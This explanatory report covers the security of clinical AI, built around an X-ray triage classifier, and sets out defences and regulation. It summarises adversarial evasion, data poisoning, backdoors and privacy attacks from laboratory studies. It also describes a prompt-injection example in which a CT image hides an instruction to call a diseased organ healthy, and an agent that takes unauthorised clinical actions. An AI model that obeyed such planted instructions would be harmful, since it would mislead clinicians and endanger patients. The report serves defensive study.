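# Securing AI used in healthcare: layered defences, published recommendations and robust training

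## How clinical AI can be attacked and what layered defence means

Clinical AI is software with a trained model whose output informs or carries out patient care, whether or not a regulator treats it as a medical device. Hospitals use it to read scans, draft notes and rank patients by urgency, and some products now act inside hospital systems, for instance by changing a patient's record. Protecting it includes ordinary hospital IT security, which keeps intruders out, records private and services running. It also includes the newer task of keeping a model's output correct when someone is trying to make it wrong. Researchers call this field adversarial machine learning. These attacks are unusual because a person can change a model's output just by submitting data to it, without breaking into the model or the computers that run it.

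Most defences for machine learning systems have been tested in experiments but not proven secure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in its taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) that cryptographers can prove certain ciphers secure under stated conditions, but that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms. A defence that has passed every test so far may still fail against the next attack, which is a good reason to use several safeguards together, an approach called layered defence.

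### An X-ray on its way to the radiologist

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and moves likely cases up the radiologist's list. A radiologist still reads every image, so the classifier affects only how soon each one is read.

The example is close to current practice. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* reports that half of England's NHS trusts already have AI tools for chest X-rays, that every trust should have them by 2029, and that the service takes more than 7 million chest X-rays a year. The tools look mainly for lung cancer. In LungIMPACT, a randomised trial across five trusts, AI prioritisation cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34, but patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven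 technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. Thirteen hours seem to matter little for a slow disease but can matter a great deal for a collapsed lung, so the harm from an attack that pushes a patient down the list depends heavily on what the patient has.

The X-ray machine saves its image as a file in DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. The file contains the pixels and a header with the patient's details. The machine sends it to the PACS, the hospital archive that stores and distributes images, and routing software copies it from there into the classifier's queue. The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the worklist software moves the examination to the top of the list. The radiologist then opens the image from the archive.

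An attacker could intervene at any of these points, or even before the image exists. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical ophthalmologist who fixes a specially made patch to the lens of a retinal camera. Anyone with write access can alter pixels, edit the header or substitute another patient's image while the file is in the archive or in transit. Many imaging systems still rely on old protocols that were never designed to be exposed to the internet, according to the University of East Anglia's *How chaos theory could turn every NHS scan into its own fortress*. If the attacker alters only the copy that goes to the classifier, the archived image is unchanged and the radiologist sees no sign of tampering.

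The model may also carry a fault that somebody planted during training or at the supplier. Or an attacker may leave the model alone and change its output, for example by overwriting a score or reordering a worklist, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of security in healthcare, lists outputs, sensors and stored data as points of manipulation.

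### The classes of attack

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the access the attack requires and what the attacker knows about the system. The main classes for the X-ray example are below.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access required | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output | The image, or the scene in front of the detector, plus knowledge of the model, queries to it or a similar model | A patient with a collapsed lung waits |
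| Data poisoning | Inserts or alters training data | A way to contribute images or labels | The model misses certain patients, or gets worse for everyone |
| Backdoor | Poisons the model so that it misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present | Training data or code, and later the input | Normal test results, then missed cases on demand |
| Membership inference | Works out from outputs whether a patient's record was in the training data | Queries to the model | Loss of privacy |
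| Model extraction | Trains a substitute on the model's answers to many queries | Queries to the model | Loss of the supplier's property, and a practice target for evasion |
| Prompt injection | Plants text that a language model reads as an instruction | A document, record or image that the model will process | A false report, or an unauthorised action |

In an evasion attack, the attacker starts from a real image *x* and searches for an adversarial example, a nearby image *x′* on which the model errs. "Nearby" means that no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε, the perturbation budget, so that |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute which direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error, change them all slightly, trim whatever exceeds the budget, and repeat.

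Finlayson and colleagues attacked three medical classifiers they had built this way, with twenty repetitions and a budget of 0.02. One, which detected pneumothorax in chest X-rays, classified 94.9% of unaltered images correctly but none of the altered ones, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%. The researchers judged the changes imperceptible to people. They had not hardened the classifier with adversarial training, in which a model also learns from altered images.

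White-box attacks require complete knowledge of the model, which is a strong assumption. The same researchers therefore also created altered X-rays using a separately trained model of the same design. When they gave these images to the original classifier, its accuracy fell to 15.1%. Attackers who can query the target model may not need a substitute. According to NIST, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

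In one control from the 2018 experiments, the researchers pasted a visible patch onto the test images. The patch was made from an ordinary X-ray and wasn't optimised to deceive the model. Accuracy barely changed, at 92.1%, but the AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539. AUROC measures how reliably a model scores sick patients above healthy ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Accuracy probably stayed high because most patients in the test set had no pneumothorax. A worklist depends on ranking, so even this crude tampering would have made the classifier nearly useless for triage.

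Poisoning requires no contact with the deployed model. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples compromised a model, typically with success rates of 60% or more. They conclude that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the dataset. In their example, 250 bad images make up 0.025% of a dataset of one million, and a radiology technician or research coordinator could contribute that many during routine work. They have only medium confidence in their scenario of a poisoned radiology model because the evidence comes from analogous studies in related domains.

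A backdoor attack requires more of the attacker. Someone has to tamper with the training data or training code so that the model learns to link a trigger to a wrong answer, and someone has to put the trigger into the patient's image later. A hospital that controls who can modify its images therefore has some protection against an undetected backdoor in a model it bought.

An attacker can carry out membership inference or model extraction just by submitting inputs to a model and reading its answers. Neither attack directly changes a patient's care, but membership inference can show that a patient's X-ray was in the training set, which reveals something about that patient's health if the set came from a tuberculosis clinic. Model extraction gives the attacker a copy of the model on which to practise attacks without the hospital seeing.

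Prompt injection does not work on a classifier that processes only pixels. It becomes possible once the hospital adds a language model, perhaps to draft the radiologist's report. Behrends (2026) reports in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* that speakers at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology discussed an abdominal CT image with a hidden instruction to ignore the disease and call the organ healthy. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can act through other software, so prompt injection could make it take a wrong action as well as write a false sentence. MedicalExpo (2026) included autonomous actions "taken with clinical privileges" among the risks in its coverage of the same congress.

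### What attackers have done so far

All of the model attacks described above were either carried out in laboratories or inferred from laboratory results. Abtahi and colleagues call their own scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". Newer work such as *No Evidence of Disease*, which examines how an attacker could manipulate models that write chest CT reports, also studies what is possible and does not measure how often anyone tries it.

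The documented damage to health services has come from ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, and from data theft. *Mapping Machine Learning–Driven Cybersecurity Solutions in Health Care*, a July 2026 review by Rajput, Zuberi and colleagues, describes the effects of three attacks. Ransomware at Synnovis, a pathology supplier in south-east London, disrupted services at 5 major hospitals and 194 primary care practices and stopped blood products from being processed for 14 weeks. The University of East Anglia estimates that the attack cost the NHS around £30 million. An attack on Ascension, a US hospital group, affected the records of 5.6 million patients and delayed treatments and appointments. Change Healthcare, a US company that handles billing and prescriptions, lost nearly $2.5 billion.

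Rajput and colleagues do not describe a manipulated clinical model in any of the three, but this kind of attack can still disable clinical AI. If ransomware locks the archive in the X-ray example, no images reach the classifier and the hospital has to go back to reading films in order of arrival, if it can read them at all.

A search of the web and news coverage up to October 2026 found no confirmed case of malicious manipulation of a clinical model in use. The search did not cover AI incident databases or the device reports that the US Food and Drug Administration collects, so it may have missed a case recorded there.

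One published account claims such an attack, and it closely matches the running example. According to AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), an intruder used a service account in the image transfer software of an NHS trust to add an invisible pattern to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over six weeks, so that the screening model would miss positive findings. The account has no named author and identifies neither the trust nor the supplier, and news searches found no corroboration. It also claims that the pattern produced confident negative results, but that the supplier noticed the attack because scores had drifted into the middle of the range, which is hard to reconcile. It is best treated as an unverified claim about a plausible attack.

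NIST records several cases of people evading deployed models outside medicine. ID.me, a US identity verification service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or other people's pictures. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages for which a commercial phishing detector had given uncertain results. The makers of those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. If attackers on hospitals behave similarly, they are more likely to start by swapping an image or editing a worklist than by carefully computing a pattern of pixels.

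The lack of confirmed clinical cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a manipulated result can look like an ordinary error. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, by rationals, describes how a healthy man in London was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025 after an AI tool had written angina and type 2 diabetes into his NHS record. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis. The NHS said a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft, become distracted and saved the wrong version. No attacker was involved, but a forged entry would have looked much the same to the nurse who questioned it.

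### Why layers have to fail separately

Layered defence means using several different safeguards, so that when an attack passes one, another can still stop it or limit the harm. To protect the X-ray classifier, the X-ray machine could compute a fingerprint of each image when it is captured, as Finlayson and colleagues suggested, and the routing software could reject any file that no longer matches its fingerprint. A screening program could look for unusual pixel patterns, and a monitor could raise an alarm when the classifier's scores shift.

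The value of these defences depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The fingerprint reveals when an intruder has edited files in the archive. It cannot detect a patch placed in front of the detector, because the machine takes the fingerprint after the patch has already altered the image. The 2018 paper focuses on fraud by people with legitimate access, such as a doctor who alters borderline images so that an insurer's software approves a procedure. Even an expert reviewer would struggle to show that anything was wrong with a borderline image.

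Some invented figures show what layers can achieve. Suppose that each of the three safeguards misses 20% of attacks. If the misses are independent, so that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next, the share of attacks that passes all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that in 10% of attacks the intruder has stolen an administrator's account that can switch off all three safeguards. Those attacks always succeed, and the other 90% face the same odds as before:

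0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.1072, or about 10.7%.

The one shared weakness lets more than thirteen times as many attacks through all three safeguards. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this. Each would miss 28% of attacks (the 10% that use the stolen account plus a fifth of the rest), so a hospital that multiplied the three miss rates together would expect 2.2% of attacks to get through, about a fifth of the true figure.

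Adding a fourth safeguard controlled by the same account hardly helps, since 10.1% of attacks still succeed. A fourth safeguard that the account cannot control, with the same 20% miss rate, reduces that to 2.1%. Protecting the account better has a similar effect. If intruders control it in 1% of attacks instead of 10%, the original three safeguards let through 1.8%.

Models can share weaknesses too. A hospital might buy a second classifier to check the first, but both may well be adapted from the same network, since many medical image models are built on a few publicly available ones. In the test that produced the 15.1% result, images altered using one model fooled a second, separately trained model about 85% of the time, compared with its ordinary error rate of about 5%. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing models from different suppliers and of different ages, and having clinicians investigate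 any disagreements. They say the proposal is unvalidated and have not assessed its cost.

Suppliers are another common point of failure, as Synnovis was for its hospitals and practices. Safeguards that work after a break-in are also little studied, although they are useful because they can still work when earlier ones have failed. Of the 45 studies of machine learning for healthcare security that Rajput and colleagues reviewed, 43 concerned identifying risks, protecting systems or detecting attacks, two dealt with the response to an attack, and none dealt with recovery.

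The radiologist seems to be the most independent layer in the example, and largely is when the attack perturbs the image. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) warn in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* that radiologists may be unable to see the alteration, but a pattern that faint also leaves the collapsed lung visible, so the remaining harm is delay.

Radiologists can struggle to recognise fabricated images. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a laboratory study in which 17 radiologists from 12 hospitals reviewed 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. Only 41% of the radiologists spotted the fakes unprompted. Once they knew the set contained synthetic images, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average, and on chest X-rays individual scores ranged from 62% to 78%, according to SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can’t Tell These AI X-Rays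 Are Fake*. Years of experience made no difference. An intruder who can replace the image in the archive could therefore deceive both the classifier and the radiologist. A fingerprint of the image, taken at the X-ray machine and stored beyond the intruder's reach, would do more to expose the swap than review by a second person.

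## Who recommends what, and with what legal force

The safety of the X-ray classifier depends on the manufacturer that trains and sells it and on the hospital that connects it to the image archive. Different documents address each of them, and the legal force of these documents varies widely. A statute binds the people it names, a regulator's guidance explains what its reviewers would like to see, and an industry guide binds nobody until a hospital writes it into its policies or a supplier contract. Most of the detailed advice on attacks against models comes from guidance and industry guides, while the laws are much more general.

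### Advice for hospitals

The fullest advice for US hospitals is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), which covers conventional models, language models and AI agents. The council is an industry body that the government recognises as an adviser on protecting the health sector. Its cybersecurity group has almost 500 members, including hospitals, insurers, device makers and health IT companies. The guide's cover is dated May, but the council's announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), gives the publication date as 1 June. The guide includes advice on how hospitals should vet suppliers, and suppliers helped to write it. The three people who led the work come from Censinet, Google and McLaren Health, and staff of the device makers Philips and BD contributed.

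In the guide, "must" marks a baseline requirement, "should" a strongly recommended practice and "may" an optional extra. None of these words has legal effect. The council states that using the guide "is not required" and does not guarantee compliance with any law. It asks hospitals that adopt the guide to turn every "must" into an enforceable internal rule, so a "must" binds staff only if their management makes it a rule.

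Inconsistent wording makes it hard to tell which measures are mandatory. In one passage, controls against prompt injection "must" include cleaning the inputs to a language model. Three pages later, hospitals "should" inspect those inputs for injection attempts. A hospital that copied only the "musts" into its policy would have to decide which passage to follow.

The council scales the committees to the size of the hospital:

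- Hospitals with fewer than 200 beds give the work to an existing committee, such as the one for quality and patient safety, and name one person to coordinate it.
- Hospitals with 200 to 500 beds set up a standing subcommittee with clinical, security, privacy and legal members.
- Larger hospitals set up a dedicated committee that reports to the board or to one of its committees.

The number of beds is a crude measure of a hospital's exposure to AI, so the council suggests that even a small hospital might need a formal committee once it has five active AI systems, or one that poses a high or critical risk. The guide's template policy lists FDA regulation among the criteria for its top risk tier, so a single X-ray classifier could be enough for a small hospital to need one.

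Another part of the guide is hard to reconcile with this flexibility. The council rates an organisation's governance from 1 to 5 and expects at least level 4 before a high-risk system such as a diagnostic model goes into use. Level 4 means the hospital has built AI governance into its purchasing and change management, tracks metrics and updates its map of applicable regulations every quarter. The overall rating is normally the lowest of three scores. A small hospital that shares out the work among existing committees may struggle to reach level 4, and a strict reading would stop it from using the classifier.

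### What the council means by red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. For AI systems that pose a high or critical risk, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends red teaming before the first deployment, after every material update to the model and at least once a year. The council treats red teaming as separate from a normal penetration test, in which testers try to break into a network. Red teamers would check whether altered inputs can manipulate the model's outputs, whether queries can extract patient data and whether the system can reach data it isn't authorised to access. For language models, they would also try prompt injection.

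All of this is recommended, not required. The section on red teaming also doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a number of attempts or the share of attacks that the model has to withstand. One hospital could have a tester edit twenty X-rays by hand, another could run the kind of optimised attack that defeated Finlayson and colleagues' pneumothorax classifier, and both could report that they had done their annual red teaming.

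Testing after updates is probably the most useful part of the recommendation. The council also wants hospitals to validate each updated model, but the measures it lists are performance, fairness, explainability and safety. A manufacturer could retrain the classifier and improve its accuracy on ordinary X-rays but also make it easier to fool. Validation on ordinary images would show the improvement but not the new weakness, which only a test with manipulated images would reveal.

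Hospitals with few resources may rely on a red-team report from the supplier and test only their own connections to the product and, where it applies, prompt injection. This division of labour is sensible because the manufacturer has the model's parameters and can run white-box attacks that a hospital usually cannot, while the hospital knows who can write to its archive. But the manufacturer also chooses the attack, so a hospital can learn little from a report that a model "resisted adversarial testing" unless it includes the attack used, the perturbation budget and the resulting robust accuracy (the share of altered images that the model still classified correctly).

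The guide also contains a template for a threat model, with a row for a "crafted radiology image" that causes a missed finding. Hospitals rate the likelihood and impact themselves as low, medium or high. Clinicians can judge impact, but estimating likelihood is close to guesswork while there are no confirmed cases.

The guide's closest thing to a specific recommendation on training methods is its advice on federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. The updates they exchange can leak information about patients. If the data are identifiable, the council says participants should require either differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model, or secure aggregation, which hides each hospital's update from the others. Both methods protect privacy but aren't meant to keep a classifier correct when someone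 alters an X-ray.

### Supplier advice and the missing playbooks

The council published a companion guide on 15 April 2026 for the risk managers, compliance teams and procurement officers who deal with AI suppliers. In its announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026), the council criticises suppliers for not reporting risks such as leaked training data and adversarial inference. Its remedies include investigating before purchase and making contracts more open. TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance tackles third-party AI risk* describes model contract language on data ownership, AI training and performance standards, and advice on validating models and planning recovery with suppliers.

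Contracts can turn voluntary advice into an obligation. If a hospital's contract for the X-ray classifier requires a new red-team report with each material update, the supplier has to provide one, even though no US law obliges the hospital to ask for it.

Two other sets of documents seem to be late. In *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025), the council promised secure-by-design guidance for AI-enabled medical devices and three playbooks, on recovery from AI incidents, threat intelligence for clinical workflows and security operations for AI systems. It planned to publish its AI guidance in stages through the first quarter of 2026, but web searches in October 2026 found neither the secure-by-design guidance nor the playbooks. In June, TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance* reported that more guidance would follow "in the coming months".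 ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), an October post from the US health department's preparedness office, mentions only the governance and third-party guides as 2026 publications.

The governance guide partly fills the gap with an incident response template. The Coalition for Health AI (2026), a non-profit, plans to release its own playbooks at the end of the year, which may also help hospitals. They will focus on how the newest general-purpose models affect hospital cybersecurity, including how attackers and defenders use them. This is a different problem from a manipulated X-ray classifier, although the same security staff will have to deal with both.

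### Duties and advice for US manufacturers

Congress imposed the main statutory duties on manufacturers when it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A manufacturer that seeks FDA authorisation for one has to:

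- submit a plan to monitor for vulnerabilities and deal with them after the device goes on sale;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates and patches;
- provide a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and other software components in the device.

An X-ray classifier sold as a medical device would normally fall under section 524B. The section's duties do not mention training data, adversarial examples or model accuracy. A software bill of materials would list the library that runs the neural network, but the statute does not require the manufacturer to list the network's training datasets. Section 524B also does not apply to clinical AI that is not a medical device, which can include software that drafts a doctor's notes.

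The FDA's separate cybersecurity guidance, updated in February 2026, explains how manufacturers can show that a device is secure, for example through threat modelling, penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds malformed data to software to see whether it fails. Its recommendations are not binding, so a manufacturer may satisfy the statute in another way, but it must still provide a bill of materials because the statute requires one.

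Fuzz testing is also a poor substitute for testing a model against evasion, because an adversarial X-ray is a valid DICOM file that the software opens normally but gives the wrong answer for.

Publications about these rules often fail to distinguish statute from guidance. FedTech's *FDA Tightens Its Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) describes the updated guidance as enacted through section 524B. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide ties the section to the privacy and security rules for patient data in one passage and correctly describes it as a law on devices in another. A hospital relying on the first passage could look for its own duties in section 524B, which addresses manufacturers.

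The FDA addressed attacks on models more directly in a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software, which lists seven example threats: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. The last three usually arise by accident, but the FDA includes them because an attacker could also cause or exploit them, for instance by manipulating training data so that a model performs worse for one group of patients. The broad list encourages manufacturers to look for harm whatever its cause, but it also makes it easier for them to present ordinary checks for bias or drift as security testing. The document was still a draft in October 2026, and even a final version would contain only recommendations.

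Manufacturers can also use CR515:2025, a report on cybersecurity for machine learning devices from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body. The FDA recognised the report in 2026, so a manufacturer can cite it in a submission and expect reviewers to know it, but citing it is optional. The council lists the report among the AI standards that hospitals should know, and a hospital could reasonably ask whether its supplier followed it.

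The rules are less settled for devices built on generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, which invites comments but creates no duties. In October, US and UK officials were still discussing how to design frameworks better suited to these products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### What US patient data law adds

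The Security Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, is legally binding on US hospitals. It requires them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient information, and it applies to the X-ray archive whether or not the hospital uses AI. One provision calls for electronic mechanisms to confirm that nobody has altered or destroyed records without authority, and the image fingerprint described earlier is one such mechanism.

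That provision is "addressable", however, which means a hospital must assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate for it. A hospital that decides against the measure must record why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. In January 2025 the health department proposed removing most of this discretion and requiring hospitals to keep an inventory of their technology, scan for vulnerabilities every six months and run a penetration test every year. The proposal is not binding until the department issues a final rule, and the existing rule applies in the meantime.

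The department has good reason to concentrate on conventional break-ins. National Law Review's *Federal Regulatory Views on Cybersecurity and AI Amidst a Growing Threat Landscape* reports figures from a September 2026 conference showing that hospitals and other organisations had notified the department of 338 large breaches so far that year, 313 of them hacking or IT incidents. Those figures count exposed records, so they would not include a model that gave a wrong answer without leaking data. The Security Rule can cover an intruder who edits an X-ray in the archive, but it does not require anyone to train a classifier that copes with the edited image.

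### Europe's binding requirement

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to defend a model against the attacks in the X-ray example. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that robust training alone will be enough.

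Much depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. A manufacturer could argue that strict access controls make adversarial training unnecessary for its product. An assessor might accept that argument for a classifier inside a closed hospital network but reject it for one that accepts images from any clinic over the internet.

The article covers medical AI through the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021 and sets its own general requirements for software security and risk management. An AI medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act if the Medical Device Regulation requires an outside body to assess it before sale. This includes most software that helps diagnose patients. Manufacturers can combine the evidence for both laws in one set of technical documents.

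The EU has postponed these duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The 2027 date applies to uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as triaging emergency patients, and the 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2028 date could matter less for medical devices, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to take them off the list of products to which Article 15 applies directly. For now, the maker of an X-ray classifier must comply with the Medical Device Regulation, but not yet with the explicit duty to address adversarial examples.

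### Voluntary references for every industry

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, applies to any industry and has no legal force. It is more specific than the health documents about how to defend a model. NIST names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main approaches that have held up against evasion. It discusses the loss of accuracy and extra computing they involve, but does not say which a developer should use. The National Law Review reports that NIST is also revising its broader AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary too.

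The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its thirteen principles apply to developers and to organisations that operate AI systems or control the data. Developers "shall" test the security of the models they release, and operators "shall" test a system, with the developer's help, before deploying it. The code is voluntary, so "shall", like the council's "must", describes what compliance involves. An NHS trust would not break the law merely by ignoring the code.

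The UK may write firmer rules for health. On 10 September, the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published an independent commission's recommendations for a future framework in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The recommendations do not change what manufacturers have to do today.

### The documents compared

| Document | Date | Addressed to | Force | Attacks covered | Robustness testing or training |
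|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Sector Coordinating Council, governance guide | 1 June 2026 | US healthcare organisations | Voluntary | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, privacy attacks, prompt injection | Red teaming before use, after material updates and yearly for high and critical risk; no pass mark |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council, third-party guide | 15 April 2026 | Hospital risk, compliance and procurement staff | Voluntary; contracts can make it binding | Supply-chain risks, training data leakage, adversarial inference | Model validation |
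| Section 524B | December 2022 | Makers of internet-capable devices | Statute | Cyber vulnerabilities in general | None specific to models |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | February 2026 | Device makers | Non-binding | Threats to devices and connected systems | Penetration and fuzz testing |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | January 2025 | Makers of AI-enabled devices | Draft, non-binding | Seven examples, including poisoning and evasion | No required method or score |
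| HIPAA Security Rule | In force; revision proposed January 2025 | US healthcare organisations and their contractors | Regulation; the proposal does not bind | Threats to patient information | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Device duties from 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI | Regulation | Poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality | "Appropriate" robustness; no required method or score |
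| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applies since May 2021 | Device makers | Regulation | IT security in general | None specific to models |
| NIST AI 100-2 | 2025 | Anyone who builds or tests AI | Voluntary | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks, prompt injection | Describes adversarial training and alternatives |
| UK AI cyber security code | January 2025 | Developers, operators and data custodians | Voluntary | Attacks on AI systems in any sector | Security testing before release and deployment |

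The documents agree that security work has to continue after a product goes into use and should match the risk. Those that discuss models in detail also treat data poisoning and evasion as real threats, although there are no confirmed clinical cases.

These documents differ more on who should do the testing. US device law and the AI Act place their duties mainly on the manufacturer. The council asks hospitals to test as well, or to obtain evidence from the supplier. The UK code gives a role to both manufacturers and hospitals. Hospitals have a role because a manufacturer cannot test an image archive it has never seen, but having every hospital repeat a white-box attack on the same classifier would waste scarce expertise.

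The council, NIST and the UK code explicitly address prompt injection, an attack on language models. The FDA's seven examples and the list in Article 15 do not include it, although the article's general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs is broad enough to cover it.

None of the laws in the table requires adversarial training or any other particular training method, and none sets a minimum robust accuracy. The guidance and voluntary documents cannot impose such requirements. The governance guide recommends that hospitals define their own minimum security criteria before a system goes live, but its sections on testing and development do not suggest a figure.

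A legal minimum for robust accuracy would be hard to write, because the figure has no meaning without a stated attack and perturbation budget. A rule that only demanded 80% would give manufacturers a reason to test against weak attacks. If the rule specified one attack, they might train against that attack and neglect others. Lawmakers would also have to decide how many missed diagnoses on ordinary images they would accept in return for better results on manipulated ones.

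Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the product. If this duty takes effect for medical devices in August 2028 as planned, a European hospital should be able to look up how its X-ray classifier was tested and compare that with the testing of a competing product. A US hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it in the contract.

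## Securing the hospital systems, image transfers and suppliers around the model

An attacker who wants to edit a stored X-ray or replace the classifier's model file first has to reach the computers that hold them. Hospitals can make this harder without changing the model, mostly with controls that security teams have used for decades. The support for these controls comes from engineering logic and from break-ins that succeeded where they were missing. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which uses medical imaging as its detailed example, does not measure how well any of them work, so it is hard to say how many attacks each one prevents.

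### How an X-ray moves through the hospital

To store an image, the X-ray machine requests an "association" (the DICOM term for a connection) with the archive. The request contains two names, called application entity (AE) titles, one for the machine and one for the archive. Once the archive accepts, the machine can send commands. C-STORE saves an image, C-FIND searches for patients and examinations, and C-GET and C-MOVE retrieve images.

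AE titles don't work as a login because software sends them in plain text and anyone can copy them, as Yaben, Elzer and colleagues explain in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026). The DICOM standard also has a field for a password or other proof of identity, but the field is optional and an archive may ignore it. Many products arrive with authentication switched off. An archive left like that will typically accept commands from any computer that can reach it, including a C-STORE command that adds a forged examination.

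Thousands of these systems are reachable from the public internet. Yaben and colleagues scanned five common DICOM ports in January 2026 and found 6,646 addresses that seemed to offer the service. They discarded 2,625 as probable decoys and faulty responses. That left 4,021, of which 3,979 accepted a connection without encryption or proof of identity, and 1,551 of those ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. The researchers sent only C-ECHO, a command that checks whether a system responds, so they did not establish how many would have released patient images. Their count includes viewing workstations and other devices as well as archives.

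Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, counted 3,627 exposed servers in late 2025 for TrendAI, a company that sells security products. Only five used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM, although some of the others may encrypt on a different port. These figures cover only servers left open to the internet, so they probably make hospitals in general look worse than they are. The problem has persisted. A similar scan, reported in Yazdanmehr's *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* (2023), found 3,806 servers, according to Yaben and colleagues. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports that more than 30 systems in the UK answered on the main DICOM port.

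Warning the owners achieved little. Yaben and colleagues warned the affected owners after a second scan in April and scanned again in May. Fewer than 5% of the changes between the two scans actually reduced risk, and the researchers could not tell whether their warnings had caused those reductions.

### Network zones, accounts and logs

Taking the archive off the public internet doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the hospital, so the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends separate environments for training, testing and using AI. A training environment has to be fairly open, because data scientists install software and bring in data from many places. The classifier that reads patients' X-rays only has to receive images from the routing software and send scores to the worklist, so a firewall can block almost everything else. With this separation, an intruder who takes over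 a data scientist's computer can't directly overwrite the model in use and would have to get a tampered version through testing and approval.

Network zones fail at the connections a hospital has to leave open. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, describe administrative assistants who manage the scanners' schedules, so their computers have access to the imaging network as well as email. One successful phishing email to an assistant gets an attacker into that network. Hardware that allows data to flow in only one direction would close some of these gaps, but Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, point out that it can't be used with the existing DICOM protocol, which requires replies. A more practical option is micro-segmentation, in which software rules allow particular devices to communicate only with each other.

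Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. A radiologist needs to open images but not replace the classifier. The same applies to software, which logs in with service accounts, keys and certificates. The classifier's account should be able to read images from its queue and write scores, but not edit or delete anything in the archive. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to keep an inventory of these machine accounts, change their credentials automatically and stop AI systems from raising their own permissions. It also rules out running an AI system under a shared staff account, since nobody could tell whether a person or the software had made a change.

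Even a well-restricted account is dangerous if its job requires broad access. The routing software has to handle every image, so whoever steals its credentials can probably tamper with every image. An administrator's account, like the stolen one in the earlier calculation, is even more dangerous. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a related problem when several hospital systems share storage, where a single infected system with unlimited write access could damage the records of all of them.

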